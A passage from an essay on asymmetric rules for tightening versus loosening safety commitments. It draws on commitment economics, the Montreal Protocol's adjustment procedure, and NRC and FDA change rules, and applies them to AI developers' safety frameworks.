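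The condition is that large needs must not become rare too quickly as needs rise. At a weight of 80%, each 1% increase in need may reduce its frequency by at most about 6%, for needs below the point where the limit applies. Amador and colleagues show that if the frequency falls faster, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some intermediate amounts. When temptation is weak, almost any pattern of needs meets the condition. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two other results in the paper and showed that the best rule may include "money burning", where a person has to waste some money to be allowed to spend more.

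Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but always wants to spend more than they would. An AI developer may be in a similar position. It knows more about its models than anyone else, and competition gives it a reason to prefer weaker safeguards. If so, a minimum standard that leaves it free to do more would be a better constraint than a fixed standard.

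The comparison depends on knowing whether the temptation is to loosen or to tighten. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments in AI frameworks have weakened them, but honest learning could produce the same pattern. If a company also tends to overreact to bad publicity, or likes strict rules because they burden smaller rivals, a one-sided limit is no longer clearly best. The model also assumes that the person cannot break or amend the limit.

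*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds a way to exceed the limit, which brings the model closer to an amendment rule. The biased party may choose freely up to a threshold, but must ask for an audit that reveals the true situation to go beyond it. Since 2010, for instance, Germany's government has been able to exceed its borrowing limit in natural disasters and other unusual emergencies outside its control. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan for paying down the extra debt. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) finds the same structure in tariff rules.

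Halac and Yared show that this arrangement is best if audits are cheap enough. Auditing every choice is never best, however cheap audits are, so the biased party should always keep some freedom to act alone. If audits cost more, reserving them for requests of intermediate size may be better, but that works only if the overseer can commit in advance to decisions that will look wasteful later. If the overseer can't commit this way, the threshold with an audit is the best of the rules that use audits.

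For an AI developer, this would mean tightening its safety commitments at will but loosening them only after an outside check. The main difficulty is the audit. It always reveals the truth in the model, but Anthropic could not establish whether the risk that prompted its ASL-3 protections was low or high. An outside auditor would often have to report that the risk is unknown, so the amendment rule has to specify what happens then. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the safeguard stays.

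### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The ability to correct a mistake also affects how high the hurdle should be. Suppose relaxing a safeguard is worth $1 million a month for a year if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe and immediately causes $100 million in damage. Loosening now has an expected value of $0.8 million. If a test will settle the question in two months, waiting for the result has an expected value of $9 million, because the company loses two months of benefits but avoids the damage.

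If the same damage instead built up evenly over the year and stopped as soon as the company restored the safeguard, loosening immediately and reversing course after a bad test result would be worth about $9.1 million, slightly more than waiting. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives, which economists call option value, is large here only if the damage is irreversible and the wait produces useful information. A waiting period without tests or reviews costs the company money and produces no such information.

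This suggests different hurdles for different commitments. A company that relaxes its protection against theft cannot undo the theft of its model weights, whereas a company that publishes risk reports less often can return to the old schedule. Relaxing security therefore deserves a much higher hurdle. Tightening can also do irreversible harm, for example if a new restriction delays research that would have prevented an attack. In such cases, the argument for caution applies to tightening too.

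In *Submajority Rules* (2005), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule examines rules that let a minority change the status quo. In two of his examples, one fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a recorded vote, and four Supreme Court justices can decide to hear a case. A rule that lets four of nine directors tighten a safeguard would also be a submajority rule. The usual objection is that the majority will reverse whatever the minority does. Vermeule answers that other rules can protect the minority's decision, as a six-vote hurdle for loosening would. Alternatively, he says, institutions can use submajority rules only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public.

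In most of Vermeule's examples, a minority can force a vote, a hearing or a disclosure, but can't set policy. They better support letting four directors demand an outside review or publish a report than letting them impose a permanent safeguard.

Even a power to force a vote can cause trouble if the hurdle is too low. Michael Rappaport's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment*, published in Law & Liberty, discusses a proposed constitutional amendment that would let a quarter of either house of Congress require both houses to vote on a federal regulation before it took effect. Rappaport supports the idea but warns that the most extreme members of both parties might object to every rule they disliked, forcing far more votes than Congress has time for.

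### The case for equal hurdles

Rappaport is also one of the main critics of unequal hurdles. He and McGinnis favor equal hurdles partly to stop legislators from protecting their current preferences against their successors. On the board of seven, for example, four frightened members can impose a standard that five members later cannot remove, even though no supermajority ever judged it worth locking in.

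Under the formula for nine directors, if missing a necessary safeguard is ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary one, equal supermajorities for tightening and loosening would block tightenings that the board ought to make. Rappaport and McGinnis defend only a strong presumption for equal hurdles, and a large difference in harm is a reason to set it aside. But their point about quality still applies, because most safeguards that pass with only four votes out of nine would be unnecessary.

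A board could answer much of the objection by voting separately on whether to add a safeguard and whether to make it harder to remove. A simple majority could add a safeguard at once, and a simple majority could remove it until six members had voted to give it extra protection. On the board of seven, the rule would still rise to 6 during the scare, but only four members would want it there, too few to give it that protection, so it would return to 4 afterwards. The drawback is that a new safeguard would have no special protection in its first months, when a company might already be under pressure to drop it.

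A more general objection comes from May's theorem, which Rappaport discusses in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*. According to the theorem, only majority rule satisfies four conditions, including neutrality, or treating both outcomes alike. An asymmetric amendment rule deliberately violates neutrality. That would be a serious fault in an election between two candidates with equal claims to fair treatment, but it is less serious in a choice between two policies when a mistake in one direction is far more harmful.

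### The regulatory ratchet

Critics of regulation have long worried that rules accumulate because they are easier to add than to remove. Bardach and Kagan (2002) call one chapter of *Going by the book*, a study of unreasonable regulation first published in 1982, "The Regulatory Ratchet". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*, US federal rules fill more than 175,000 pages, and agencies add thousands of rules a year while seldom removing old ones. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, which examines American states during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how policies adopted in a crisis often become permanent.

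The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, argues that if people tighten rules after every disaster but never loosen them after a long quiet period, they might as well adopt the stricter rules now, since the rules can move in only one direction. That pattern is inconsistent, because if an accident should raise someone's estimate of a danger, a period without accidents should lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Unlike a rule that forbids loosening altogether, an asymmetric amendment rule can allow for this if it requires strong evidence for loosening but counts a good safety record as part of that evidence.

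Others doubt that regulation usually tightens. The Incidental Economist replies to Hanson that rules often weaken under pressure from special interests. Bagley and Revesz find little support for the belief that US agencies systematically regulate too much. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, describe pressures both to tighten rules and to loosen them. Politicians compete to offer voters more protection. But the costs of a rule often fall on a few businesses that can organize against it, while its benefits are spread over millions of people who cannot easily organize to support it.

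AI developers have an even stronger reason to resist accumulation, because they pay for their own safeguards. Without an amendment rule, their frameworks are more likely to weaken over time than to strengthen. The ratchet is therefore mainly a risk that a new rule could create, particularly if it locks in detailed procedures that soon become outdated. Extra process can also lead decision-makers to avoid it. Coglianese and Kagan report that some US agencies facing heavier review allegedly gave up making rules or pursued their goals by other means. A developer facing a high hurdle for loosening its framework might likewise reinterpret the text instead of amending it.

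### Reluctance to tighten

People may also refuse to adopt a rule that they cannot later undo. During the scare, the two board members who normally prefer levels 3 and 4 would like a stricter rule for a while. But if they expect the scare to pass, they can foresee that the stricter rule would remain afterwards. If both vote against moving from 4 to 5, only three supporters remain and the rule stays at 4. The high hurdle for loosening then prevents a tightening that five of the seven members wanted at the time.

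Temporary safeguards would reduce this reluctance. If the stricter level expired after six months unless the board renewed it, those two members could support it without risking a permanent change. A company could reserve the high hurdle for safeguards it expects to need for years. It might still make its lasting promises weaker from the start because they would be hard to loosen, as governments have done with tariff ceilings.

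## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It originally covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and foams, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its members have since made it much stricter, partly through a procedure in Article 2(9) that lets them change the limits without each country having to ratify the change. *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution* (Gehring 2007) describes this as a power to adjust the targets, "in practice to tighten" them. The procedure sets the same hurdle for loosening a limit as for tightening it, even though the treaty's history makes it look like a successful ratchet.

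### From expert review to binding limit

Any adjustment must be based on an expert assessment. The parties, meaning the countries bound by the treaty, must review its limits at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they appoint panels of experts, who report on the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs. The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.

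At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. Under the original text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), an adjustment needed the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting. The parties in favor also had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change that nearly every other party wanted.

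In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* records. The two thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote. Suppose 150 developing countries and 48 others all vote. A proposal needs 132 votes, including at least 76 from the first group and 25 from the second. A proposal supported by every developing country and 24 of the others would fail, even with 174 of the 198 votes. In this example, any proposal that reaches 132 votes must have at least 84 from developing countries, so only the other group's majority is an additional requirement.

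An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all the parties, and the new limit takes effect six months later unless the decision sets a different date. The United Nations followed this timetable for the adjustments of 1997. With the two six-month periods combined, a proposal normally takes at least a year to become binding, whether it tightens or loosens a limit.

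Many environmental treaties let a majority change a technical annex, but a country that objects can usually opt out. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, knows of no environmental treaty besides the Montreal Protocol that explicitly lets its members' conference impose new obligations on all members. Gehring argues that governments accepted this procedure because the political risk was low. When they agreed to it, they knew which chemicals it covered and expected to phase them out in the foreseeable future.

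The parties have apparently never voted on an adjustment. Gehring found that they had adopted every adjustment up to that time by consensus, and they did so again in September 2007. Fitzmaurice writes that Article 2(9) "has never been used", but this can only be true of its voting provision, since the parties had already adopted seven rounds of adjustments. They avoid votes on other matters too. In July 2026, a long dispute over membership of the committee that handles violations nearly led to what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* called "an unprecedented vote", but the parties settled it without one.

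The possibility of a vote may still matter, because a country that expects to lose has a reason to negotiate for better terms instead of refusing. Fitzmaurice suggests that this may help the parties reach consensus, but nobody can observe how the negotiations would have gone without the option of a vote.

### New chemicals need an amendment

The adjustment procedure applies only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The process usually takes years and leaves countries with different obligations. By November 2004, according to Gehring, 175 of the 188 parties had accepted the 1990 amendment, but only 84 had accepted the 1999 one. In 1990 the parties tried to speed up the process by letting that year's amendment take effect after 20 ratifications, when the usual rule would have required 38.

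The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 is the latest example. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older refrigerants and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Most developed countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The negotiations took seven years. The amendment came into force in January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it, and by October 2026 it covered 175 of the 198 parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The parties can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, but those limits do not apply to the 23 countries that have not ratified the amendment.

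An AI safety framework could make a similar division, with a quick procedure for changing an existing capability threshold and a slower one for covering a new kind of danger. The slower procedure could be a serious weakness for AI, because a model may develop a dangerous ability that the framework does not yet cover. Under an asymmetric amendment rule, extending the framework to a new danger would count as tightening and should go through the quick procedure.

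Article 2(11) of the Protocol makes a country's own policy easier to tighten than to loosen, because it allows any party to take stricter measures than the treaty requires. A country can ban a chemical early without anyone's permission, but it needs a collective decision to use more than its limit. This resembles the minimum level of saving in the model by Amador and colleagues. But tightening the common minimum that applies to all parties takes the same procedure as loosening it.

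### How the limits changed

The parties adjusted the treaty in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The first two rounds made the limits on CFCs much stricter. The original treaty only required developed countries to halve their consumption by mid-1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The table shows each version's limit on a developed country's CFC consumption, as a share of its 1986 level.

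| Year | 1987 text | After 1990 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The 1987 treaty required only a freeze on halon consumption at 1986 levels. The 1990 adjustment cut consumption to half that level from 1995, and the 1992 adjustment cut it to zero from 1994. Developing countries generally had ten more years to comply.

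Later rounds of adjustment mostly tightened the controls further. In 1995 the parties lowered a cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs. They also set 2010 as the date for developed countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Two years later they moved that date to 2005. In 1999 they began to phase out the extra CFCs that developed countries could still make for developing ones. In 2007 they moved the main HCFC phase-out in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment in the following decade.

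The direction of some of these changes can be hard to judge from their wording. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in a version that includes all changes up to 2018, allows CFC consumption of 150% of the 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992. That period lasts 18 months, so the yearly rate is still 100%, although the figure looks like a large increase. The parties were only switching the accounts to calendar years.

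A change in 1995 was similarly harmless. The treaty measures each chemical by multiplying its weight by a factor for how much ozone it destroys. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties lowered the factor for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This didn't let countries use more of it, because the treaty limits methyl bromide separately from other chemicals, as a percentage of past use. A country that had used 1,000 tonnes and had to cut its use by a quarter could use 750 tonnes under either factor. CFCs share a single limit, so lowering one CFC's factor would let a country use more of it without cutting back on the others. A direction test therefore has to compare what the party may do before and after the change, not just the numbers in the text.

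### Whether the procedure is a ratchet

Article 2(9) does not clearly forbid loosening. It lets the parties decide on "further adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption, and the word "adjustments" would add little if only reductions were possible. The 1987 version also included "from 1986 levels", which might have supported a narrower reading, but the parties deleted that phrase in 1990. However, the treaty's preamble makes the elimination of these chemicals its ultimate objective, so a country could argue that an adjustment must not work against that aim.

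The parties' practice supports the broader reading. Under the earlier rules, developed countries could use up to 0.5% of their baseline amount of HCFCs from 2020 until 2030, but only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that existed at the start of 2020. In 2018, the parties used the adjustment procedure to also permit servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns with medical sprays. They made a matching change for developing countries.

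This was a loosening, because it permitted uses that the treaty would otherwise have banned, but it was very small. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use no more than 5 tonnes a year, and the final end date stayed the same. The example shows that the parties can use Article 2(9) to loosen limits, and that they needed no larger majority or additional evidence to do so. It does not show that they would find it easy to relax a major limit.

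The 1987 treaty contained one asymmetric amendment rule. The second step of the CFC phase-out, from 80% of 1986 consumption to 50%, would happen automatically unless the parties decided otherwise. Cancelling it required the votes of two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption. An ordinary adjustment, including a deeper cut, required the same share of votes, but those parties had to represent only half of consumption. Two thirds of the parties voting, if they represented 60% of consumption, could therefore have deepened the cut but not cancelled it.

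An earlier draft from UNEP, the UN's environment program, had also required the support of parties representing only half of consumption to cancel the cut, but the negotiators raised that threshold in the final text. The final rule combined two devices for making a rule asymmetric, a default in favor of the stricter limit and an unequal vote. The parties never tested this combination, because in 1990, long before the cut was due, they replaced the clause with a faster phase-out. This removed the special threshold and put the new limits under the ordinary adjustment procedure.

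### Relief through exemptions

Countries that still needed a banned chemical have usually sought exemptions instead of trying to loosen the limits. The ban on CFCs exempts uses that the parties agree are essential. In 1992 they decided that an essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no feasible alternative. The best-known case was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to deliver the medicine. Exemptions let patients keep their inhalers while manufacturers developed new ones, and the limit for other uses stayed at zero.

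For methyl bromide the parties created a looser "critical use" exemption, which can apply if a ban would significantly disrupt a market. The United States had used 25,528 tonnes in 1991, the baseline year. Its limit fell to 30% of that in 2003 and was due to fall to zero in 2005. American farmers said they had no adequate substitute for methyl bromide on many crops, and the government asked for a large exemption. The parties failed to agree in November 2003 and had to hold a special meeting the following March.

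At that meeting they approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses in the United States for 2005, about 35% of the baseline. At most 7,659 tonnes of this could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stockpiles. The treaty's schedule set the American limit at zero, but the exemption allowed as much new supply as in each of the two previous years, so the schedule alone did not show how much the United States could produce or import.

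The exemptions shrank. The parties had to approve new amounts for each year, and the American total fell to about 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year for which the country received an exemption. Farmers lost their easy access to methyl bromide about a decade late. This is still a better record than that of the American fuel waivers of 2026, which the EPA could renew on its own authority, whereas a country that wants a methyl bromide exemption must explain its need to other governments, some of whose farmers have already stopped using the chemical.

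The limits on methyl bromide also permanently exclude the amounts that countries use to kill pests in goods before shipment or in quarantine. The parties do not have to approve these uses each year, so they have no regular occasion to reduce them. In an AI developer's commitments, an exemption that expires unless an outsider renews it would be much safer than a general exclusion in the definition of a safeguard.

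The American exemption also led to a court case about whether the parties' decisions have legal force. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA over the rule that put the exemption into effect. It argued that the agency had violated the parties' conditions by allowing too much new production while companies still held large stockpiles. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group in *NRDC v. EPA* in August 2006, holding that the parties' decisions on critical uses were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce.

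The court's concern was partly constitutional. The Senate had approved the treaty but not the later decisions, and treating those decisions as binding law would have let an international meeting make American law without Congress or the president. Adjustments have a stronger legal position than the exemption in this case because the treaty makes them binding on all parties and the US Clean Air Act includes them in its definition of the Protocol.

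In this case, the United States needed other countries' approval for its exemption, but once it had that approval, no American court would enforce the conditions attached to it. Similarly, an AI developer that promised to get an outside body's consent before suspending a safeguard could get the consent and then ignore its conditions, unless a contract or law gave someone the power to enforce them.

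### Why the parties kept tightening

Since the procedure treats tightening and loosening alike, something else must explain why nearly all the changes tightened the controls. One reason is that substitutes turned out to be available. In 1987 many companies expected replacements for CFCs to be scarce and expensive. But in March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company that sells the replacement gains from a faster ban on the original, so the most powerful potential opponents of tightening had a reason to support it. Methyl bromide had no easy replacement, and the United States pushed for large exemptions for it.

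The expert panels helped by making the progress of substitutes hard to dispute. They included people from the industries that used the chemicals and from companies that made the alternatives. Gehring argues that once a shared assessment shows that substitutes exist, a government can no longer oppose a ban by claiming there are none. It has to admit that it is protecting its own industry or agree to what the panels consider feasible. Reviews were also scheduled regularly, so nobody had to persuade the parties to reopen the question.

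Money was essential to persuading developing countries to join. In 1990 the parties amended the treaty to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra costs of compliance. Its budget for the first three years was between $160 million and $240 million, and Gehring credits it with opening the way for several important developing countries to join. The same amendment allowed a developing country to give notice that it could not meet its obligations because the money or technology had not arrived. The parties then had to consider its case, and could not start proceedings against it for violating the treaty in the meantime. The financial help and the option to ask for relief made tightening easier for developing countries to accept.

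The size of the fund is still disputed. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate. If the shortfall causes countries to miss their HFC targets, the parties may face more pressure to loosen the limits than they did with CFCs.

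The treaty also required its members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later exports to them. This gave countries that wanted to keep trading in these chemicals a strong reason to join and accept the limits.

All this suggests that the adjustment procedure did more to speed up tightening than to cause it. Governments meeting in Helsinki in 1989 declared that they wanted a faster phase-out, a year before they made it binding. The procedure then spared them a separate round of ratifications for the CFCs and halons in the original treaty. Without it, they would probably still have agreed to phase out these chemicals, but some countries would have been bound years later than others, as happened with the amendments.

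AI developers lack most of these advantages. DuPont could sell a safer refrigerant in place of a CFC, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model may have nothing equally capable to sell. Scientists could measure ozone loss and link it to particular chemicals, whereas Anthropic could not establish whether the risk behind its ASL-3 protections was high or low. If developers adopted a procedure like Article 2(9), which makes tightening and loosening equally hard, commercial pressure could lead them to use it mostly for loosening. The Protocol's scheduled reviews, advance notice and expiring exemptions would still help them, but they would need to make loosening harder than the ozone treaty now does.

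## Nuclear plant safety plans and drug warning labels

American nuclear plants and drug makers already work under asymmetric amendment rules. A nuclear plant's operator can strengthen its emergency plan on its own, but it needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make the plan less effective. A drug maker can add a warning to a label before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the new text, but it must normally wait for approval to remove one. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decide on changes together, whereas under these rules a single company first judges whether a change strengthens or weakens its plan or label. Much therefore depends on whether the company judges correctly and on who notices if it doesn't.

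### Three tests for a nuclear plant

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations sets separate tests for changes to three kinds of document. Paragraph (a) covers the quality assurance program, which describes how the operator makes sure safety equipment is properly designed, built and maintained. Paragraph (p) covers security plans, and (q) the emergency plan. The section appears in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

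| Document | The operator may make a change alone if it does not | Report to the NRC | Route for other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance program | Reduce the commitments the NRC accepted | With the regular update of the plant's safety report | NRC approval, or 60 days without a reply |
| Security plans | Decrease their effectiveness | Within two months | License amendment |
| Emergency plan | Reduce its effectiveness | Within 30 days, with a summary of the operator's analysis | License amendment |

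The quality assurance test compares the new promise with the old one, so an operator that wants to audit a supplier every three years instead of the promised two is reducing a commitment, even if the parts would be just as good. The regulation lists some changes that do not count as reductions, such as replacing specific job titles with general ones. An operator may also adopt an exception that the NRC has already approved elsewhere if the same reasons apply to its own plant, so one approved loosening can spread to other plants without further approval.

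Under the emergency plan test, as revised in 2011, a "reduction in effectiveness" is a change that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, such as notifying the authorities. An operator could replace one notification system with another if its analysis showed that the new one worked as well. But the definition refers to a single function, so as worded, it would not let better training make up for slower notification. By the same logic, an AI developer that lowered a capability threshold but weakened the safeguard attached to it would be loosening its framework.

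The operator must also show that the changed emergency plan still meets the NRC's minimum standards. This is a separate condition, so an operator whose plan exceeds the minimum cannot cut it back to the minimum without approval. For security and emergency plans, the operator must keep a record for three years of each change it makes without approval.

If the NRC does not respond, a plant operator can loosen its quality assurance commitments but not its security or emergency plans. To reduce a quality assurance commitment, the operator must give its reasons and explain why the program would still meet the NRC's criteria. The regulation treats the change as accepted when the NRC approves it by letter, or after 60 days if the NRC has not replied. Reductions to security and emergency plans have no such deadline. The operator must apply to amend its license, which involves public notice and a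 chance for affected people to request a hearing, and the stricter plan stays in force until the NRC decides. An AI developer that copied the 60-day rule could weaken a safeguard whenever its outside reviewer was too busy to reply in time.

### When an operator misjudges a change

In November 2005, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast removed a table from their emergency procedures. During an accident, the plant has to advise local officials on how to protect people within ten miles. Staff used the table to look up which zones were at risk for a given wind direction. The plant had begun giving its advice by zone three years earlier, and none of the zones covered the ocean. The table still included the ocean, so it could reasonably have led staff to give advice about people in boats. After the table was removed, staff had no instructions to give that advice.

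The plant did not ask for approval, and the gap lasted more than eight years. According to the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2014), an inspection report, plant staff noticed the gap in November 2013, after learning that other plants near large bodies of water gave such advice. They believed the county's procedures were adequate because in a general emergency the county would recommend that the Coast Guard evacuate boats within five nautical miles. The inspectors answered that the plant had to give its own advice and could not assume others would decide correctly without it.

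NRC's *Final Significance Determination of White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2015) rated the error's safety significance as low to moderate. The NRC did not fine the company, but it refused a request for leniency because the plant had missed so many chances to find the mistake. Annual audits had not caught it. Drills had not covered the whole ten-mile zone, including the water, and staff acknowledged that fuller drills might have revealed the problem years earlier. The company also admitted that it had not properly evaluated whether the change reduced the plan's effectiveness, and began rechecking every change made since the NRC first approved the plan.

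The danger to the public was small, since local governments would still have acted. But the plant made this mistake under a legally binding rule, with audits and outside inspections. Two changes together created the gap. The switch to zones did no obvious harm while the table remained, and removing the table could then look like tidying up. Someone who compares each version only with the one before it can easily miss this kind of loosening.

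A second case involved emergency action levels, the readings or events at which a plant must declare an emergency. They work much like capability thresholds in an AI safety framework. Between October 1998 and December 1999, the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin changed its levels without approval, in ways that made its emergency plan less effective. NRC inspectors found this in 2003, during a special inspection that followed serious problems with a cooling system. The agency proposed a $60,000 fine the following March, according to Nuclear Management Company's *Reply to a Notice of Violation*.

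Operators did not always have clear instructions on which changes needed approval. The NRC acknowledged that its 2003 guidance on emergency action levels had not explained its expectations well enough, and gave more detail at a public workshop in April 2004. It also told operators to get formal approval before moving from certain older sets of levels to a new one. With this rule, no one has to classify every detail of a complete replacement. A similar rule would have sent version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy through the harder process without anyone first sorting its 86 material changes into tightening and loosening.

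### A hurdle for the regulator

The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, makes it hard for the NRC to tighten requirements for existing plants. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that the NRC demands because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that the added protection justifies the cost.

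The NRC does not have to pass this test when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to make a plant comply with existing rules or with the operator's own written commitments. A federal appeals court required the first exception. In 1987 it struck down an earlier version of the rule because that version could have let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what level of protection was adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year.

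The case for the backfit rule is that companies spend billions of dollars on plants designed to meet current requirements, and they could not predict what a plant would cost if the NRC could add requirements whenever it saw a small benefit. But together with the tests in section 50.54, the rule gives operators a reason not to volunteer improvements. If a better alarm system would make an emergency plan slightly more effective, but not enough to pass the cost test, the NRC cannot require it. An operator that adds the system to its plan anyway may later need the agency's permission to remove it. Operators therefore have a reason to hold back similar to that of the board members who vote against a temporary safeguard because they expect it to become permanent.

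### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. In July 2026, the agency proposed a rule of more than 550 pages that would narrow the emergency plan test, among many other changes. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, said in the NRC (2026) announcement that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". The agency estimates that the whole proposal would save the NRC and the industry $1.86 billion.

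The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would limit the reduction-in-effectiveness test to the most important parts of an emergency plan. These include classifying and assessing emergencies, notifying the authorities, protecting the public, and having enough staff and suitable facilities. An operator could cut back any other part without approval as long as it still met the NRC's minimum requirements.

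Requiring approval only for the most important changes is reasonable. The erroneous changes at Diablo Canyon and Point Beach would still have needed it, because they concerned advice on protecting the public and the classification of emergencies. However, the NRC does not name drills among the most important parts of a plan, even though drills can reveal failures in those parts. Better drills might have exposed the error at Diablo Canyon.

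The NRC would also stop requiring operators to have people from outside the emergency program review all of it, because the agency considers this redundant with its own oversight. At Diablo Canyon, the plant's audits missed the error for eight years, but the NRC's oversight did not catch it either. The agency is also reducing that oversight. Recent reforms have cut direct inspection hours by about 40%, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that NRC staff have also proposed replacing eight of the eleven basic procedures for security inspections, including one on "Security Plan Changes", with two new ones that keep their most important elements. If operators can make more changes alone while inspectors check less, the rule depends more on the company's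 own judgment.

The president's order also told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is underway. The agency's proposal responds to this order and also gives companies more freedom to change designs themselves. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change to a plant adds no more than a minimal risk (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Where these changes apply, they make it harder for the regulator to tighten requirements and easier for companies to loosen them, the reverse of an asymmetric amendment rule for safety.

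In June 2026 the agency separately proposed changes to its security requirements. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) presents the changes as a way to improve efficiency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that they would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists, and that the aim was simply to save the owners money.

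Neither proposal had become final by September 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January 2027 as the expected date for the security rule and February 2027 for the licensing rule. The tests in section 50.54 cannot stop the NRC from adopting either rule, because they bind the operators and not the agency that wrote them. In some other fields, Congress has passed laws that forbid the regulator itself to weaken a standard.

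### Stronger warnings before approval

The FDA approves a new prescription drug and its label together. The label is a long document for doctors, with sections on uses, doses, warnings and side effects. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* generally requires the drug's maker to get the agency's approval before changing the label, except for editorial and similar minor changes, which the maker can report once a year.

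The main exception, 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6)(iii), lets a drug maker use a new label as soon as the FDA receives the application, if the change reflects newly acquired information and is one of a few listed types. The maker may add or strengthen a warning, or an instruction that makes the drug safer to use. It may also delete a false or unsupported claim that the drug works, so removing text can count as tightening. The FDA still reviews the change and can reject it later.

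The drug rule therefore handles doubtful cases differently from the nuclear tests. A nuclear operator may make a change without prior approval if its own analysis finds no reduction, while a drug maker may do so only if the change is on the list. This leaves less room for a company to convince itself that a change is harmless, but it also delays useful changes that nobody thought to list.

A drug maker needs some evidence even to strengthen a warning. The FDA (2008) confirmed in a rule that a maker could use the exception only for newly acquired information, and could add or strengthen a warning only with sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. Such information can include a new analysis of old data. The evidence does not have to prove the link, so a maker can warn about a danger well before scientists are certain of it.

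### How the freedom to warn led to liability

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth, by IV push, which sends the drug directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but it did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead of IV push, even though a drip was much less likely to cause this injury.

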